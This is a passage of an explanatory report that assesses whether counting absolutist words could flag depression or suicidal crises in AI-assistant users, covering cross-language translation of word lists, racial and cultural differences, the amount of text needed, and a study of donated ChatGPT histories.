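If depressed people don't use more absolutist words when they get worse, their higher use of these words may be a lasting habit. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone looked for such a habit in seven recovery forums, sections of the depression and suicidal-ideation forums for members who felt they were no longer depressed.

The 558 recovery members had a mean index of 1.31%, compared with 1.45% on the depression forums and 0.97% on the control forums, so about 70% of the gap between depression and control forums remained. The recovery members' posts also contained more positive emotion words than those of any other group in the comparison.

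Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone offer two explanations. Absolutist thinking may be a vulnerability that people have before they become depressed and that makes another episode more likely. Or depression may leave a "scar" by permanently changing how people write. Distinguishing the two would require writing samples from before people's first episode. In either case, a gate would keep flagging people who had recovered. If scores follow bell curves, a threshold that flags 20% of control members and 41% of depression forum members would also flag about 35% of recovery members.

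However, the study compared different people and didn't follow anyone from illness to recovery. Some members of the recovery forum may still have been unwell, since they kept visiting it. Others came from the suicidal-ideation forums, where the index was highest, so their use of absolutist words may have fallen a lot. The cheerful tone could also have raised the index, as in the five-star reviews, because encouragement such as "never give up" counts as absolutist.

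Absolutist language could also be something between a state and a trait. *Cognitive reactivity versus dysfunctional cognitions* describes the theory that depressive beliefs can lie dormant after recovery until a stressful event or low mood reactivates them. If absolutist language worked this way, it should increase when a vulnerable person's mood drops, but Bauer and colleagues found no such increase.

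Studies of relapse have followed the same patients over time, but with questionnaires instead of word counts. In *How does cognitive therapy prevent relapse in residual depression?* (2001), Teasdale and colleagues studied 158 patients who still had some symptoms after treatment. They counted how often each patient answered "totally agree" or "totally disagree" on five questionnaires about depressive thinking. Patients who gave more of these answers were more likely to relapse, whichever end of the scale they chose. Cognitive therapy reduced these answers, which seemed to explain how it prevented relapse. How strongly patients agreed with the depressive statements did not explain it.

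This is the best support for the idea that absolute thinking matters regardless of its content, but later studies have not clearly confirmed it. In *Extreme response style and symptom return after depression treatment* (2014), which followed 104 patients who had responded to treatment, the total number of extreme answers didn't predict whether symptoms returned within two years. Some extreme answers can be healthy, such as totally disagreeing that your worth depends on other people's opinions. Patients were more likely to relapse if a larger share of their extreme positive answers seemed to reflect a habit of answering that way instead of a healthy belief.

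Brouwer, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Dysfunctional attitudes or extreme response style as predictors of depressive relapse*, found a similar result in 255 recovered patients, but they warn that they did not correct for running many tests. Separating habit from healthy belief would be even harder with a word count, because "I'm totally fine" would score the same whether it was true or a reflex.

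Petersen, Feldman and colleagues (2007), in *Extreme Response Style in Recurrent and Chronically Depressed Patients*, measured extreme answers before and after eight weeks of treatment with the antidepressant fluoxetine:

| Result of treatment | Extreme answers before | Extreme answers after |
|---|---|---|
| No response | 53.4% | 46.9% |
| Response without full remission | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Remission | 29.8% | 19.2% |

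These figures suggest that extreme answers reflect both a person's current state and a lasting trait. They became less common during treatment, especially among patients who improved. But patients who didn't respond still gave more of them after treatment than patients who reached remission had given while depressed. A single cutoff would mostly have separated these two groups, so it would have been a poor guide to who was currently ill.

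Petersen and colleagues then followed 132 patients in remission, half of whom received cognitive behavioural therapy as well as fluoxetine. Extreme answers at the start of this phase didn't predict relapse. In the group taking only fluoxetine, the average number of extreme answers to 11 questions about needing approval rose from 2.7 to 4.3, while in the therapy group it hardly changed. The two groups did not differ significantly in relapses or in how their symptoms changed. Petersen and colleagues note that relapses might have followed later, but during the study, a rise in extreme answers would have been a poor warning sign.

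## Other languages and cultures

If individuals differ in how often they normally write "always" and "never", languages and communities may differ too. People all over the world use AI assistants, but the 19-word list is in English, and most of the research based on it has been on English speakers. In other languages, the link with depression might not exist, or it might appear at a different rate of absolutist words, so that a threshold chosen for English speakers would flag too many people in one country and too few in another.

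### Four more forum studies

Al-Mosaiwi repeated the forum study in German, French, Russian and Spanish for his thesis. He found forums by searching Google for translated terms such as "depression forums", and read them in Google Translate to check that they were suitable. He selected posts by the same rules as in the English study. He aimed for six depression forums and six control forums in each language, but found only five depression forums in French, so he used five French control forums. The control forums covered subjects such as parenting, gardening, work and student life.

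These are the average scores on the absolutist index, with the English results for comparison:

| Language | Control | Depression | Suicidal ideation | d between members (depression against control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1.34% | 2.03% | 2.08% | 0.71 |
| French | 1.13% | 1.54% | 1.54% | 0.52 |
| Russian | 0.84% | 1.54% | 1.56% | 0.97 |
| Spanish | 0.93% | 1.55% | no forum found | 0.76 |
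| English | 0.97% | 1.45% | 1.80% | 0.52 |

The depression forums scored significantly higher than the control forums in all four new languages. The effect sizes in the last column are calculated from the members' standard deviations. The published effect sizes, from 2.26 for French to 4.77 for Russian, are much larger because they again describe differences between forums.

This is good evidence that the original result is not specific to English. In three of the four languages, the difference between individual depression forum members and control members was larger than in English, though still modest. If scores follow bell curves, the AUROC ranges from 0.64 in French to 0.75 in Russian, so even in Russian a random control member would outscore a random depression forum member a quarter of the time.

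Al-Mosaiwi infers that the phenomenon "is not specific to any given culture or language", which goes too far, because all five languages are Indo-European and come from Europe. The doubts about the English forums also apply here. In addition, three of the six German control forums were sections of one Swiss magazine's website. The address he lists for one of the Spanish depression forums seems to point to a thread on a social phobia site about why people from Antioquia, in Colombia, are so conceited, though this may be a copying error. Most of the control forums were about practical matters, so they do less than the English asthma and cancer forums to rule out the explanation that people on depression forums are simply writing about a different topic.

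He also compared absolutist words with two older markers, using LIWC's own translated dictionaries. These are the forum-level effect sizes for depression against control:

| Language | Absolutist words | "I" words | Negative emotion words |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 2.96 | 1.63 | 3.80 |
| French | 2.26 | 1.49 | 2.80 |
| Russian | 4.77 | 4.47 | 5.67 |
| Spanish | 2.90 | 2.40 | 4.04 |

Absolutist words were a better marker than "I" words in every language tested, and negative emotion words were better than both. Al-Mosaiwi considers the comparison with negative emotion words less meaningful, because they reflect what people think, while absolutist words reflect how they think. That distinction matters to a psychologist testing a theory of depression, but negative emotion words are still the better marker for someone building a detector, because they detect more.

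The absolutist index still differed between the groups after he adjusted for pronouns and negative emotion words. His test results imply that group membership then accounted for about 7% of the remaining variation between members in German, 4% in Spanish, 2% in Russian and less than 1% in French. Before the adjustment, the difference was largest in Russian, where it was equivalent to nearly a fifth of the variation. Russian members' pronouns and negative emotion words apparently already provided most of the information that their absolutist words did.

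### No extra rise on suicidal forums

For triage, the most useful part of the English result was that the index was higher on suicidal-ideation forums than on depression forums. This difference did not appear in any of the three other languages in which Al-Mosaiwi could test it. The gaps were 0.05 percentage points in German, 0.02 in Russian and zero in French.

He found only one suicidal-ideation forum in each of these languages, compared with four in English, and he suggests that more data might have revealed a difference. The confidence intervals give this some support. On the logarithmic scale he used to analyse the scores, the English gap is about 0.06, and the intervals for German, French and Russian run from roughly −0.1 to 0.1, so they don't rule out a gap as large as the English one.

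However, all three estimates are close to zero, which would be a slightly odd coincidence if the true gap were as large as in English. Al-Mosaiwi also suggests that English-language suicide forums may differ more from depression forums than suicide forums in other languages do. If so, the English result partly reflects how English speakers have organised their forums and may not apply to suicidal people who write elsewhere.

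### An English cut-off abroad

The average index for control forums ranges from 0.84% in Russian to 1.34% in German. This gap of 0.50 percentage points is slightly larger than the 0.48-point gap between depressed and control members in English. The language someone writes in can therefore affect their score as much as whether they write on a depression forum.

Suppose a company sets its cut-off midway between the English control and depression averages, at (0.97 + 1.45) / 2 = 1.21%, and then launches the same gate everywhere. The German control average is already above that. If scores follow bell curves, the gate would flag these shares of forum members:

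| Language | Control members above 1.21% | Depression forum members above 1.21% | Cut-off that flags 20% of controls | Depression forum members above that cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39% | 59% | 1.69% | 41% |
| German | 56% | 77% | 2.05% | 49% |
| French | 45% | 64% | 1.68% | 44% |
| Russian | 27% | 66% | 1.35% | 59% |
| Spanish | 34% | 65% | 1.52% | 51% |

More than half of the people on ordinary German forums would trigger the gate, twice the share on Russian ones. The percentages are rough because real scores bunch up near zero, but the order of the languages should hold. Bauer and colleagues recorded never-depressed German speakers whose average was even higher, at 1.60%, which is above the average for English depression forums.

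The last two columns show one remedy, a separate cut-off for each language. Holding false alarms at 20% of controls would require a cut-off of 2.05% in German and 1.35% in Russian. Separate cut-offs solve the problem of levels differing between languages, but they require suitable data in every language the assistant supports, and the gate would still miss between two-fifths and three-fifths of depression forum members.

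Comparing each user's score with their own past average would avoid the need for a common cut-off, but people's scores did not reliably rise when they felt worse.

### "Ganz" and other translation problems

The German average may be high because of the word list rather than the speakers. Al-Mosaiwi put the 19 English words through Google Translate and asked native speakers to refine the results. Bauer and colleagues were more careful in their study of German speech. Two native German speakers translated the list, a third person translated it back into English, and the two English versions agreed 95% of the time.

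Both German lists include "ganz", which was the most common hit in the speech study. It is the normal translation of "whole", as in "der ganze Tag" ("the whole day"), but before an adjective it often means "quite" or "rather". Someone who says "Mir geht es ganz gut" usually means they are doing fairly well. "Rather" is on Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone's comparison list of non-absolutist words, so "ganz" belongs on both the absolutist and the non-absolutist list.

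Translating back into English doesn't reveal this problem. "Whole" becomes "ganz", and "ganz" becomes "whole" again, so the check succeeds even though "ganz" can also be a hedge meaning "fairly". To find out how many of the hits were hedges, someone would have to mark which sense each speaker intended in a sample of real sentences.

Bauer and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity but argue that it doesn't necessarily undermine their findings, because the words may indicate vague, overgeneralised thinking instead of exaggeration. This is possible, since both "the whole day was awful" and "it was quite awful" lack detail. But it changes the theory considerably. The original idea was that depressed people leave out nuance, and a word that adds nuance can't support that. If absolutes and hedges both count as signs of depression, it is hard to say what result would count against the theory.

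"Muss" and "müssen", also on Al-Mosaiwi's German list, are another likely reason for the high German scores. They translate "must", but German speakers use them for everyday obligations where English speakers normally say "have to". "Ich muss morgen arbeiten" ("I have to work tomorrow") scores 25% in German and zero in English.

The other lists have gaps that are easy to miss without knowing the languages. English uses "must" for every subject, but Spanish and French verbs change with the subject. The Spanish list, as Al-Mosaiwi prints it, contains "debe" ("he or she must") but not "debo" ("I must"). The French list likewise contains "doit" but not "dois". Both lists therefore leave out the demands people make of themselves, which are central to Ellis's theory.

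The Russian list has "должен", the masculine form of "must", but not the feminine "должна". If a man and a woman both write that they must succeed, only the man's sentence counts. The list also lacks "никогда" ("never"). Some entries in the German and Spanish lists seem to be left over from the machine translation, such as the German noun "Konstante" (a mathematical or physical constant) and the Spanish verb "completar" ("to complete").

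These invented sentences show how such errors affect scores. The indexes assume that the program matches the entries exactly as printed:

| Sentence | Meaning | Index in the original | Index in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mir geht es heute ganz gut (German) | I'm doing quite well today | 17% | 0% |
| De rien (French) | You're welcome | 50% | 0% |
| No quiero nada, gracias (Spanish) | I don't want anything, thanks | 25% | 0% |
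| Todos me odian (Spanish) | Everyone hates me | 0% | 33% |
| Je dois réussir (French) | I must succeed | 0% | 33% |
| Я никогда не буду счастлива (Russian) | I will never be happy | 0% | 20% |

The three harmless sentences score well above zero in the original language and zero in English, while the three worrying ones do the reverse. "Todos me odian" scores zero because the Spanish list includes "todo" and "todas" but not "todos", the usual word for "everyone". The index therefore doesn't measure the same thing in each language, although these sentences were picked to expose the gaps and don't show how often such errors happen. The lists still separated depression forums from controls, which suggests the underlying difference is fairly robust, and better lists might separate them further.

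The subtraction step makes comparison even harder. Al-Mosaiwi lists the false-hit phrases only in English and doesn't mention subtracting any in the other four languages. If he didn't subtract them, "nicht immer" ("not always") counted as absolutist in German while "not always" did not in English, which would raise the German scores slightly for everyone.

### Phrases about suicide

Translating lists of suicidal phrases causes similar problems. In *Lexicography Saves Lives (LSL)*, Schoene, Ortega and colleagues (2024) machine-translated 50 English words and phrases associated with suicidal thoughts into 200 languages. At least two native speakers then rated the translations in each of five languages, including on whether people would use the phrase when talking about suicidal thoughts. On average, 96% of phrases passed this test in Galician, 86% in Danish, 80% in Catalan, 74% in German and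 48% in Finnish.

Machine translation turned "my suicide letter" into "Mein Selbstmordbrief", which is grammatical, but Germans would hardly ever say it. They would normally write "Abschiedsbrief" (farewell letter), which doesn't mention suicide. A list translated from English also can't include expressions that have no English counterpart, such as "stille træskoene" (to put down one's clogs), which Danish raters contributed and which means to die.

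This was a small pilot with raters who had no training in mental health, so the percentages are rough. Absolutist words are also easier to translate than idioms, because every language has some way to say "always" and "nothing". But the project shows that a translation nobody uses is useless for detection, even if it preserves the meaning of the original phrase.

### How languages express "all" and "nothing"

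Even with a perfect list, differences in grammar would affect how often absolutist words are counted. English speakers can say either "I have nothing" or "I don't have anything", and only the first counts as absolutist, because Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone's experts rejected "anything". In Spanish, the normal way to say either is "No tengo nada", which contains the word for "nothing". French and Russian work similarly. Speakers of these languages will therefore use absolutist words in many sentences where an English speaker could avoid them.

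The English list of absolutist words excludes "not nothing" and "not never" as false hits, on the assumption that two negatives cancel out. In Spanish and Russian, a second negative usually reinforces the first, so a literal translation of this rule could remove hits that should count.

Some languages pack more into each word than English does. "Full time" is two words in English, and "full" is on the absolutist list, but German joins them into "Vollzeit", which an exact match for "voll" would miss. In Finnish, the single word "talossanikin" means "in my house, too". Even when the absolutist words match perfectly, a lower word count raises the score. One hit in a 100-word English text gives an index of 1%, but if a Finnish translation needs only 70 words, the same hit gives 1.4%, which is above the English cut-off of 1.21%.

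Written Arabic attaches "and" and many pronouns to the neighbouring word, so "and all of them" can be a single word that a search for "all" would not match. Chinese and Japanese normally have no spaces between words, so a program has to decide where each word ends before it can calculate the percentage of absolutist words, and two programs may divide the same text differently. Chinese speakers tend to add "dōu" ("all") to a sentence that already contains "everyone", so a list with both words would count one idea twice.

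A company could avoid some of this by translating each message into English before counting. A good translator would translate "ganz gut" as "quite well". But "Ich muss arbeiten" could become either "I must work", which scores 33%, or "I have to work", which scores zero, so the index would partly measure the translator's style.

Translation may also lose information that matters more than the absolutist words. *A Survey on Multilingual Mental Disorders Detection from Social Media Data* (Bucur, Zampieri and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which language models assessed posts about depression and suicidal thoughts better in the original Arabic than in English translation. The models in that study are old, but the result suggests that having a model read the original is better than translating it and counting absolutist words.

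### Blogs and questionnaires in the United States

People who share a language can also differ in how they use it. Survey researchers studied extreme responding, the tendency to choose the ends of a rating scale, before anyone compared these groups' use of absolutist words. Al-Mosaiwi cites several American surveys in which Black respondents chose the ends more often than White respondents did. Other studies found that Latin American respondents also chose them more often, while Asian Americans chose them less often. The research goes back at least to a 1967 comparison of Japanese and American students.

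If these answers reflected absolutist thinking, groups that give more of them should also use more absolutist words. Al-Mosaiwi tested this with 200 blogs by Americans, 50 from each of the four groups. The groups did not differ significantly on either the 19-word list or the list of absolute words from his review study. They differed only in their use of words that suggest moderation, such as "but" and "somewhat", which the absolutist index ignores. These words made up 1.36% of the text in blogs by Latin American authors and 1.78% in blogs by White authors.

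This is only weak evidence that a gate based on absolutist words wouldn't flag one ethnic group more than another, because the study is small. With 50 blogs per group, a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if d is about 0.56 or more. The study could easily have missed an ethnic difference as large as the one between members of English depression and control forums (d = 0.52).

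The method had other problems. Al-Mosaiwi found the blogs through searches such as "black bloggers" and judged most bloggers' ethnicity from their photographs. Some blogs supplied as few as 200 words, so each absolutist word in them added half a percentage point to the rate. The bloggers were writing for the public about food, travel, politics and fashion, which is quite different from telling an assistant about a bad night. He notes that the overall pattern was in the direction the surveys would predict, though it was not significant.

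The survey results are also a poor guide to what people write. People may choose "strongly agree" because it seems the natural way to say yes, or avoid it out of modesty, so their answers may not reflect whether they think in absolutes. The relapse studies have the same problem because they counted extreme answers, and they may have partly measured a habit that people learned from those around them.

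### Depression markers and race

A marker could also be equally common, on average, in two groups but linked to depression in only one. Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, found this pattern for the pronoun "I". White participants who reported more depression used "I" more in their Facebook posts, but there was no such link among Black participants. Models that predicted depression severity from the posts also worked much worse for Black participants.

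As far as the published summaries show, Rai and colleagues did not report a test of absolutist words. HealthDay's *AI Model Can Predict Depression Severity From White People's Facebook Posts* (2024) lists the language features as first-person pronouns and negative emotions. The study therefore doesn't establish whether absolutist words fail in the same way. The predictive models offer a small, indirect clue because they used BERT, a language model that processes whole passages, including words like "always" and "never". If absolutist words had been a strong sign of depression in the Black participants' posts, the models might have detected it.

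The result is a reason for caution about the absolutist index, because the link between "I" and depression has been studied much more and still may not hold for Black Americans. Among the studies of absolutist words described here, only the blog research reported results separately by race, and it did not measure depression.

De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, disputes the suggestion that depression may not show in Black people's language. He points out that Facebook is very public, and that people who face racism may have more reason to keep mental illness private there. They might express it in text messages, in therapy or to a chatbot, which people tend to see as less judgemental. He adds that Black Americans differ a great deal among themselves, and that newer models might detect signs that BERT missed.

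His argument is plausible, and it is more encouraging for AI assistants than for programs that scan social media. But it is only a possibility until someone tests it on private conversations. HCPLive's *i usage predicts depression severity in white but not black individuals* reports that the researchers acknowledged studying only two racial groups and only Facebook.

Population monitoring has the same weakness. In Science News' *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people’s Facebook posts*, Munmun De Choudhury, a computer scientist who studies mental health on social media, said the findings could have "profound public health implications" because early-warning programs might overlook depression in a large part of the population. The search index that Adam-Troïan and Arciszewski compared with suicide rates could overlook some groups in a similar way, because it pools everyone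 in a state.

### Languages and writers not yet covered

None of the studies described here applied the absolutist index to Chinese, Arabic, Japanese or Portuguese, so its value in those languages is not established. Bucur and colleagues list 108 collections of social media posts for detecting mental disorders in languages other than English, with Chinese and Arabic among the best represented, but researchers can freely download only 23 of them. Their survey discusses markers such as "I", sentiment and metaphor, but not absolutist words.

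Studies of Chinese and Romanian speakers did not find the usual link between using "I" and depression. Bucur and colleagues point out that speakers of both languages often leave out the subject of a sentence, so "I" is less common to begin with. This can't be the whole explanation, because Spanish speakers also leave out the subject, and "I" words still distinguished the Spanish depression forums. Reviewers also disagree about Chinese. Song, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Depression Assessment using Machine Learning*, cite a study of the Chinese platform Sina as evidence that depressed people use more first-person pronouns.

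Absolutist words may work better across languages than "I", since speakers can't drop "never" from a sentence without changing its meaning. But each language would need its own word list and check for idioms. In Brazil, people greet each other with "Tudo bem?", literally "Everything well?", and the usual answer is "Tudo bem". A Portuguese list that included "tudo" would give both an index of 50%.

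Cultures also differ in what people disclose. Bucur and colleagues describe research in which people from collectivist cultures revealed less about themselves online. In some cultures, people are more likely to describe distress as pain or tiredness, which is more socially acceptable. "My back hurts and I can't sleep" contains no absolutist or emotion words. De Freitas and colleagues found that many apps respond better to explicit statements about mental health than to vague ones, so people who express distress indirectly may be at a disadvantage with more sophisticated systems as well.

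People who write in a second language are another untested group. A learner may know "always" and "very" long before "I tend to" or "more or less", so a limited vocabulary could look like absolutist thinking. Or they might write short, plain sentences with few absolutist words. Bucur and colleagues also cite evidence that non-native English speakers prefer their first language for intimate disclosures on social media, and that those posts are more often negative. An assistant that had seen only someone's English messages would have little evidence of how they write when upset, and switching languages might itself change their index.

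No study described here measured the index in autistic people either. People often describe autistic thinking as black and white, and if that carried over into word choice, some autistic users would have high scores even when they were well. This is speculation based on a stereotype and could easily be wrong. Autism is among the conditions with the least data in the collections that Bucur and colleagues surveyed.

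Religious language contains many absolutes. A New Testament verse tells Christians to "Rejoice always, pray continually, give thanks in all circumstances", which has an index of 22%. Someone who quotes scripture for comfort could therefore score far above a despairing person who doesn't. But religious speech can also add hedges, as when Muslims say "inshallah" ("God willing") about their plans. Emphatic speech outside religion could also raise the score. A teenager who writes that "literally everyone" was at a party and it was "totally" amazing may just be talking the way their friends do. None of the studies described here measured how much such habits raise the index, so it isn't known which communities a single cut-off would most often flag by mistake.

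## How much text is needed, and what chatbot conversations show

Even a good word list in the right language is unreliable on a very short text. The forum studies used at least 100 words from each person, but a message to an AI assistant may have only ten, and its absolutist index then depends heavily on chance.

### One message of 50 words

Fifty words is fairly long for one message in a conversation. *Affective Conditioning on Hierarchical Networks applied to Depression Detection* (2020) reports that clients averaged 43 tokens (roughly, words) per turn in a collection of psychotherapy sessions, and people tend to type less than they say. In *The Expressions of Depression and Anxiety in Chinese Psycho-counseling* (2025), clients' messages averaged only about 18 words or characters.

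Suppose that every word someone writes has the same chance, p, of being absolutist, whatever the words around it. For a writer at the average rate of the English control forums, p is 0.97%. For a writer at the average rate of the suicidal-ideation forums, it is 1.80%. The chance that a message of n words contains no absolutist words is (1 − p)ⁿ, so for 50 words:

Control rate: 0.9903⁵⁰ = 0.61

Suicidal-forum rate: 0.982⁵⁰ = 0.40

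About 39% of messages at the control rate would therefore contain at least one absolutist word, while 40% of messages at the suicidal-forum rate would contain none. A gate that flagged every message with an absolutist word would misclassify about two in five messages at either rate.

| Absolutist words in the message | Index | Messages at the control rate | Messages at the suicidal-forum rate |
|---|---|---|---|
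| 0 | 0% | 61% | 40% |
| 1 | 2% | 30% | 37% |
| 2 | 4% | 7% | 17% |
| 3 or more | 6% or more | 1% | 6% |

One absolutist word in a 50-word message gives an index of 2%, so a message of that length can't match the control rate of 0.97% or the suicidal-forum rate of 1.80%. If the gate required two absolutist words, it would flag about 8.5% of messages at the control rate but only 23% at the suicidal-forum rate. The AUROC for a single message is about 0.63.

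Checking every message makes false alarms more likely. Someone who writes at the control rate and sends ten 50-word messages has a 59% chance of triggering the two-word gate at least once.

### Enough words to tell two writers apart

An assistant could reduce the effect of chance by pooling a user's messages. In a text of n words, chance gives the index a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which shrinks as the text gets longer. To flag only 5% of texts at the control rate (p₁) and miss only 5% at the suicidal-forum rate (p₂), the threshold has to be 1.645 standard deviations above p₁ and 1.645 below p₂. That requires:

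n = [1.645 × (√(p₁(1 − p₁)) + √(p₂(1 − p₂))) / (p₂ − p₁)]²

n = [1.645 × (0.0980 + 0.1330) / 0.0083]² ≈ 2,100 words

A text of 2,100 words, equivalent to 42 messages of 50 words each, would contain about 20 absolutist words at the control rate and about 38 at the suicidal-forum rate, so the threshold would be about 28.

The gap between the rates is squared in this formula, which means that halving the gap roughly quadruples the text required. Separating the average rates of other forums takes far more text:

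| Rates to separate | Words needed |
|---|---|
| Control (0.97%) and suicidal ideation (1.80%) | 2,100 |
| Control (0.97%) and depression (1.45%) | 5,600 |
| Depression (1.45%) and suicidal ideation (1.80%) | 14,000 |

One conversation rarely supplies that much text. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) describes a collection of 102,740 ChatGPT conversations with an average of 5.28 turns. Even if every turn were a 50-word message from the user, the average conversation would contain only about 264 words. A gate with a threshold of four absolutist words would flag about 25% of conversations of that length if users wrote such words at the control rate, and would miss about 30% if they wrote them at the suicidal-forum rate.

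These figures are optimistic because they were calculated as if everyone in a group used absolutist words at the same underlying rate. Some people who are well write "always" a lot and some suicidal people hardly ever do, and more text would not correct for that.

The forum data allow a rough estimate of how much unlimited text could help. The 19 control forums had about 30,000 words each and 2,373 members in total, or around 240 words per member. Chance alone would give texts of that length a standard deviation of about 0.63 points. The observed standard deviation was 0.85, so chance may account for about 55% of the variance between members' scores (0.63² / 0.85²).

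After the same correction in the other groups, the AUROC for suicidal-ideation forum members would rise from 0.73 to about 0.8 against controls, but only from 0.60 to about 0.63 against depression forum members. Both corrected figures could be a little higher, since members wrote texts of different lengths and the shortest were especially noisy. Even so, more text would mainly help distinguish suicidal people from people who are well, and would do little to distinguish them from people who are depressed.

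By the same estimate, only about 14% of the variation between 50-word messages by control members would reflect lasting differences between the writers. Psychologists call this share the reliability of a score, and they would reject a questionnaire this unreliable. Low (2026) points out that researchers who use language models to measure psychological states in text generally don't test the models for reliability and validity as they would a questionnaire. A company that scored its users' messages by counting words would need to run the same tests.

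### Words come in clusters

The calculations also assume that absolutist words occur independently, so that writing "never" once doesn't make another "never" more likely. In real writing, they tend to cluster. Someone describing a bad weekend may use "never" five times in one message and then not again for a week.

Altmann, Pierrehumbert and Motter (2009), in *Beyond word frequency*, measured this clustering in an online discussion group about evolution and creationism, which contained about 200 million words. For each of the 2,128 most frequent words, they counted how many words separated one use from the next. If τ is that distance, the share of gaps longer than τ closely followed the formula:

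F(τ) = exp(−aτ^β)

Here a depends on how common the word is, and β shows how much it clusters. A β of 1 means the word falls at random, and a lower β means more clustering. "Theory" and "also" each appeared about once every 820 words, but β was 0.46 for "theory" and 0.85 for "also". People use "theory" repeatedly while discussing theories and then stop, whereas "also" fits any subject. *Constrained surrogates for arbitrary families of continuous probability distributions* (2026) reported a similar contrast in a book by Darwin, where function words were spaced almost at random and topic words such as "strait" came in clusters.

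Absolutist words are probably spread through text more like "also" than "theory". Altmann and colleagues put "everyone" in a class of words that cluster less than ordinary nouns, and "certainly" had a β of about 0.80. If the gaps are independent of one another, a β between 0.80 and 0.85 means that a sample has to be about 1.4 to 1.6 times as long to be equally precise, which raises the 2,100 words to roughly 2,900 to 3,300. For a word that clusters as much as "theory", the multiplier would be about 6.4. Absolutist words therefore need less text than words tied to a topic, but still far more than a chat message provides.

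Even the higher estimate may be too low, because Altmann and colleagues found that short gaps tend to follow short gaps, which adds to the clustering.

### Other estimates of how much text is enough

Studies of personality have also found that a stable score takes thousands of words. Haber (2015), in *On the Stability of Online Language Features*, studied people who had written at least 15,000 words in tweets, emails or a company's online communities, and compared scores from part of each person's text with scores from all of it. With 4,000 to 5,000 words, personality scores were off by less than 10 percentile points on average, so someone at the 50th percentile might appear to be at the 58th. It took much more text to be 95% confident that the error was that small.

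Those scores combine many word categories, so some of the errors cancel out. That is less likely with a score based on 19 words.

Haber also found that consecutive tweets were a worse guide to someone's usual language than the same number of tweets picked at random from their history. This is a problem for a crisis detector, which has to rely on the latest messages. The extra variation in consecutive messages could be useful if it reflected the person's mood, but Bauer and colleagues found no reliable rise in absolutist words when people felt worse.

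Zamani, Buffone and Schwartz (2018), in *Predicting Human Trustfulness from Facebook Language*, likewise predicted how trusting people were more accurately when those people had written more words. LIWC leaves some of its summary scores blank when a text is too short, such as the single word "Stop". The absolutist index has no such safeguard, so a message that reads only "Never" scores 100%.

Researchers can discard short texts. *Predicting Mental Health Status in Remote and Rural Farming Communities* excluded every counselling session in which the client typed fewer than 30 words, which removed 381 of 1,154 sessions and 50 of the 320 clients. Many of these clients had lost their connection or had to leave. An assistant would have to decide what to do about such people, and someone who types "I can't do this" and disappears may be in more danger than someone who stays to talk.

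The remaining sessions averaged 357 words, including the therapist's. If half of those were the client's, collecting 2,100 words would take about 12 sessions, but the average client had 3.6.

### 187,093 ChatGPT conversations

Sehgal and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on absolutist words in conversations with an AI assistant. They recruited 766 people in the US, UK and Canada through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person donated their ChatGPT history and completed the PHQ-8, an eight-question survey of depressive symptoms over the previous two weeks. Of the participants, 195 scored 10 or more, which means at least moderate symptoms. The histories contained 187,093 conversations, with a median of about 105 per person.

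Participants with higher symptoms used 4.33 absolutist words per 1,000, compared with 3.68 for the rest. Every participant counted equally, so a few heavy users couldn't dominate the averages. The gap was statistically significant, even after adjustment for other differences between participants, but small (d = 0.22). If scores followed bell curves, the AUROC would be about 0.56, and a cutoff that flagged 20% of participants with lower symptoms would flag about 27% of those with higher symptoms.

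A crisis detector would be more interested in what people had written lately. Sehgal and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with only the conversations from the last few weeks or months before the survey:

| Conversations included | Participants | Absolutist words per 1,000, lower symptoms | Absolutist words per 1,000, higher symptoms | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 766 | 3.68 | 4.33 | 0.22 | 0.009 |
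| Last 90 days | 722 | 3.98 | 4.82 | 0.16 | 0.103 |
| Last 60 days | 714 | 3.99 | 4.65 | 0.13 | 0.204 |
| Last 30 days | 686 | 4.16 | 4.84 | 0.10 | 0.265 |
| Last 14 days | 638 | 4.09 | 4.85 | 0.13 | 0.212 |

The difference wasn't significant in any of the recent periods, but the gap between the averages didn't shrink. It was 0.65 words per 1,000 over the whole history and 0.76 over the last 14 days. The effect size fell because individual scores became more spread out, with an implied standard deviation of about 3 words per 1,000 for whole histories and nearly 6 for the last 14 days. That is expected with less text per person, so the link with depression may well have been as strong as before but harder to detect, and the same noise would affect a gate.

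Several other measures distinguished the groups better, both over the whole history and in the two weeks that the survey asked about:

| Measure | d, whole history | d, last 14 days | Significant in last 14 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative self-focus | 0.45 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Loneliness or isolation | 0.38 | 0.32 | Yes |
| Interpersonal problems | 0.37 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Mental-health conversations | 0.36 | 0.28 | Yes |
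| Use between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. | 0.36 | 0.27 | Yes |
| First-person singular pronouns | 0.29 | 0.15 | No |
| Absolutist words | 0.22 | 0.13 | No |

Each of the top four measures is the share of a person's conversations that GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, labelled as having that content. Sehgal and colleagues describe the labels as exploratory and unvalidated. The late-night measure uses only the time of day, yet it separated the groups better than absolutist words did.

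They also trained programs to predict which participants had higher symptoms from their language. The best one used all of LIWC's categories, applied to the users' own messages, and reached an AUROC of 0.591. Its precision (another name for positive predictive value) was 0.341, and its recall (another name for sensitivity) was 0.487. For this group of participants, those figures imply roughly these results:

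| | Higher symptoms | Lower symptoms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 184 | 279 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 387 | 487 |
| Total | 195 | 571 | 766 |

The program missed more than half of the people with higher symptoms, and about two-thirds of those it flagged had lower symptoms. If it had flagged people at random, about three-quarters would have had lower symptoms, the same share as among all participants. Sehgal and colleagues say the program did not perform well enough for screening or triage. A newer language model that read the conversations themselves might do better, but the program they tested already had far more information than a count of absolutist words provides.

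The study also measured depressive symptoms rather than crises, and the PHQ-8 leaves out the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts. Absolutist words could therefore still be more common in conversations during a suicidal crisis. People who had written something very private may also have been less willing to donate their chat history.

### Why ChatGPT users have such low scores

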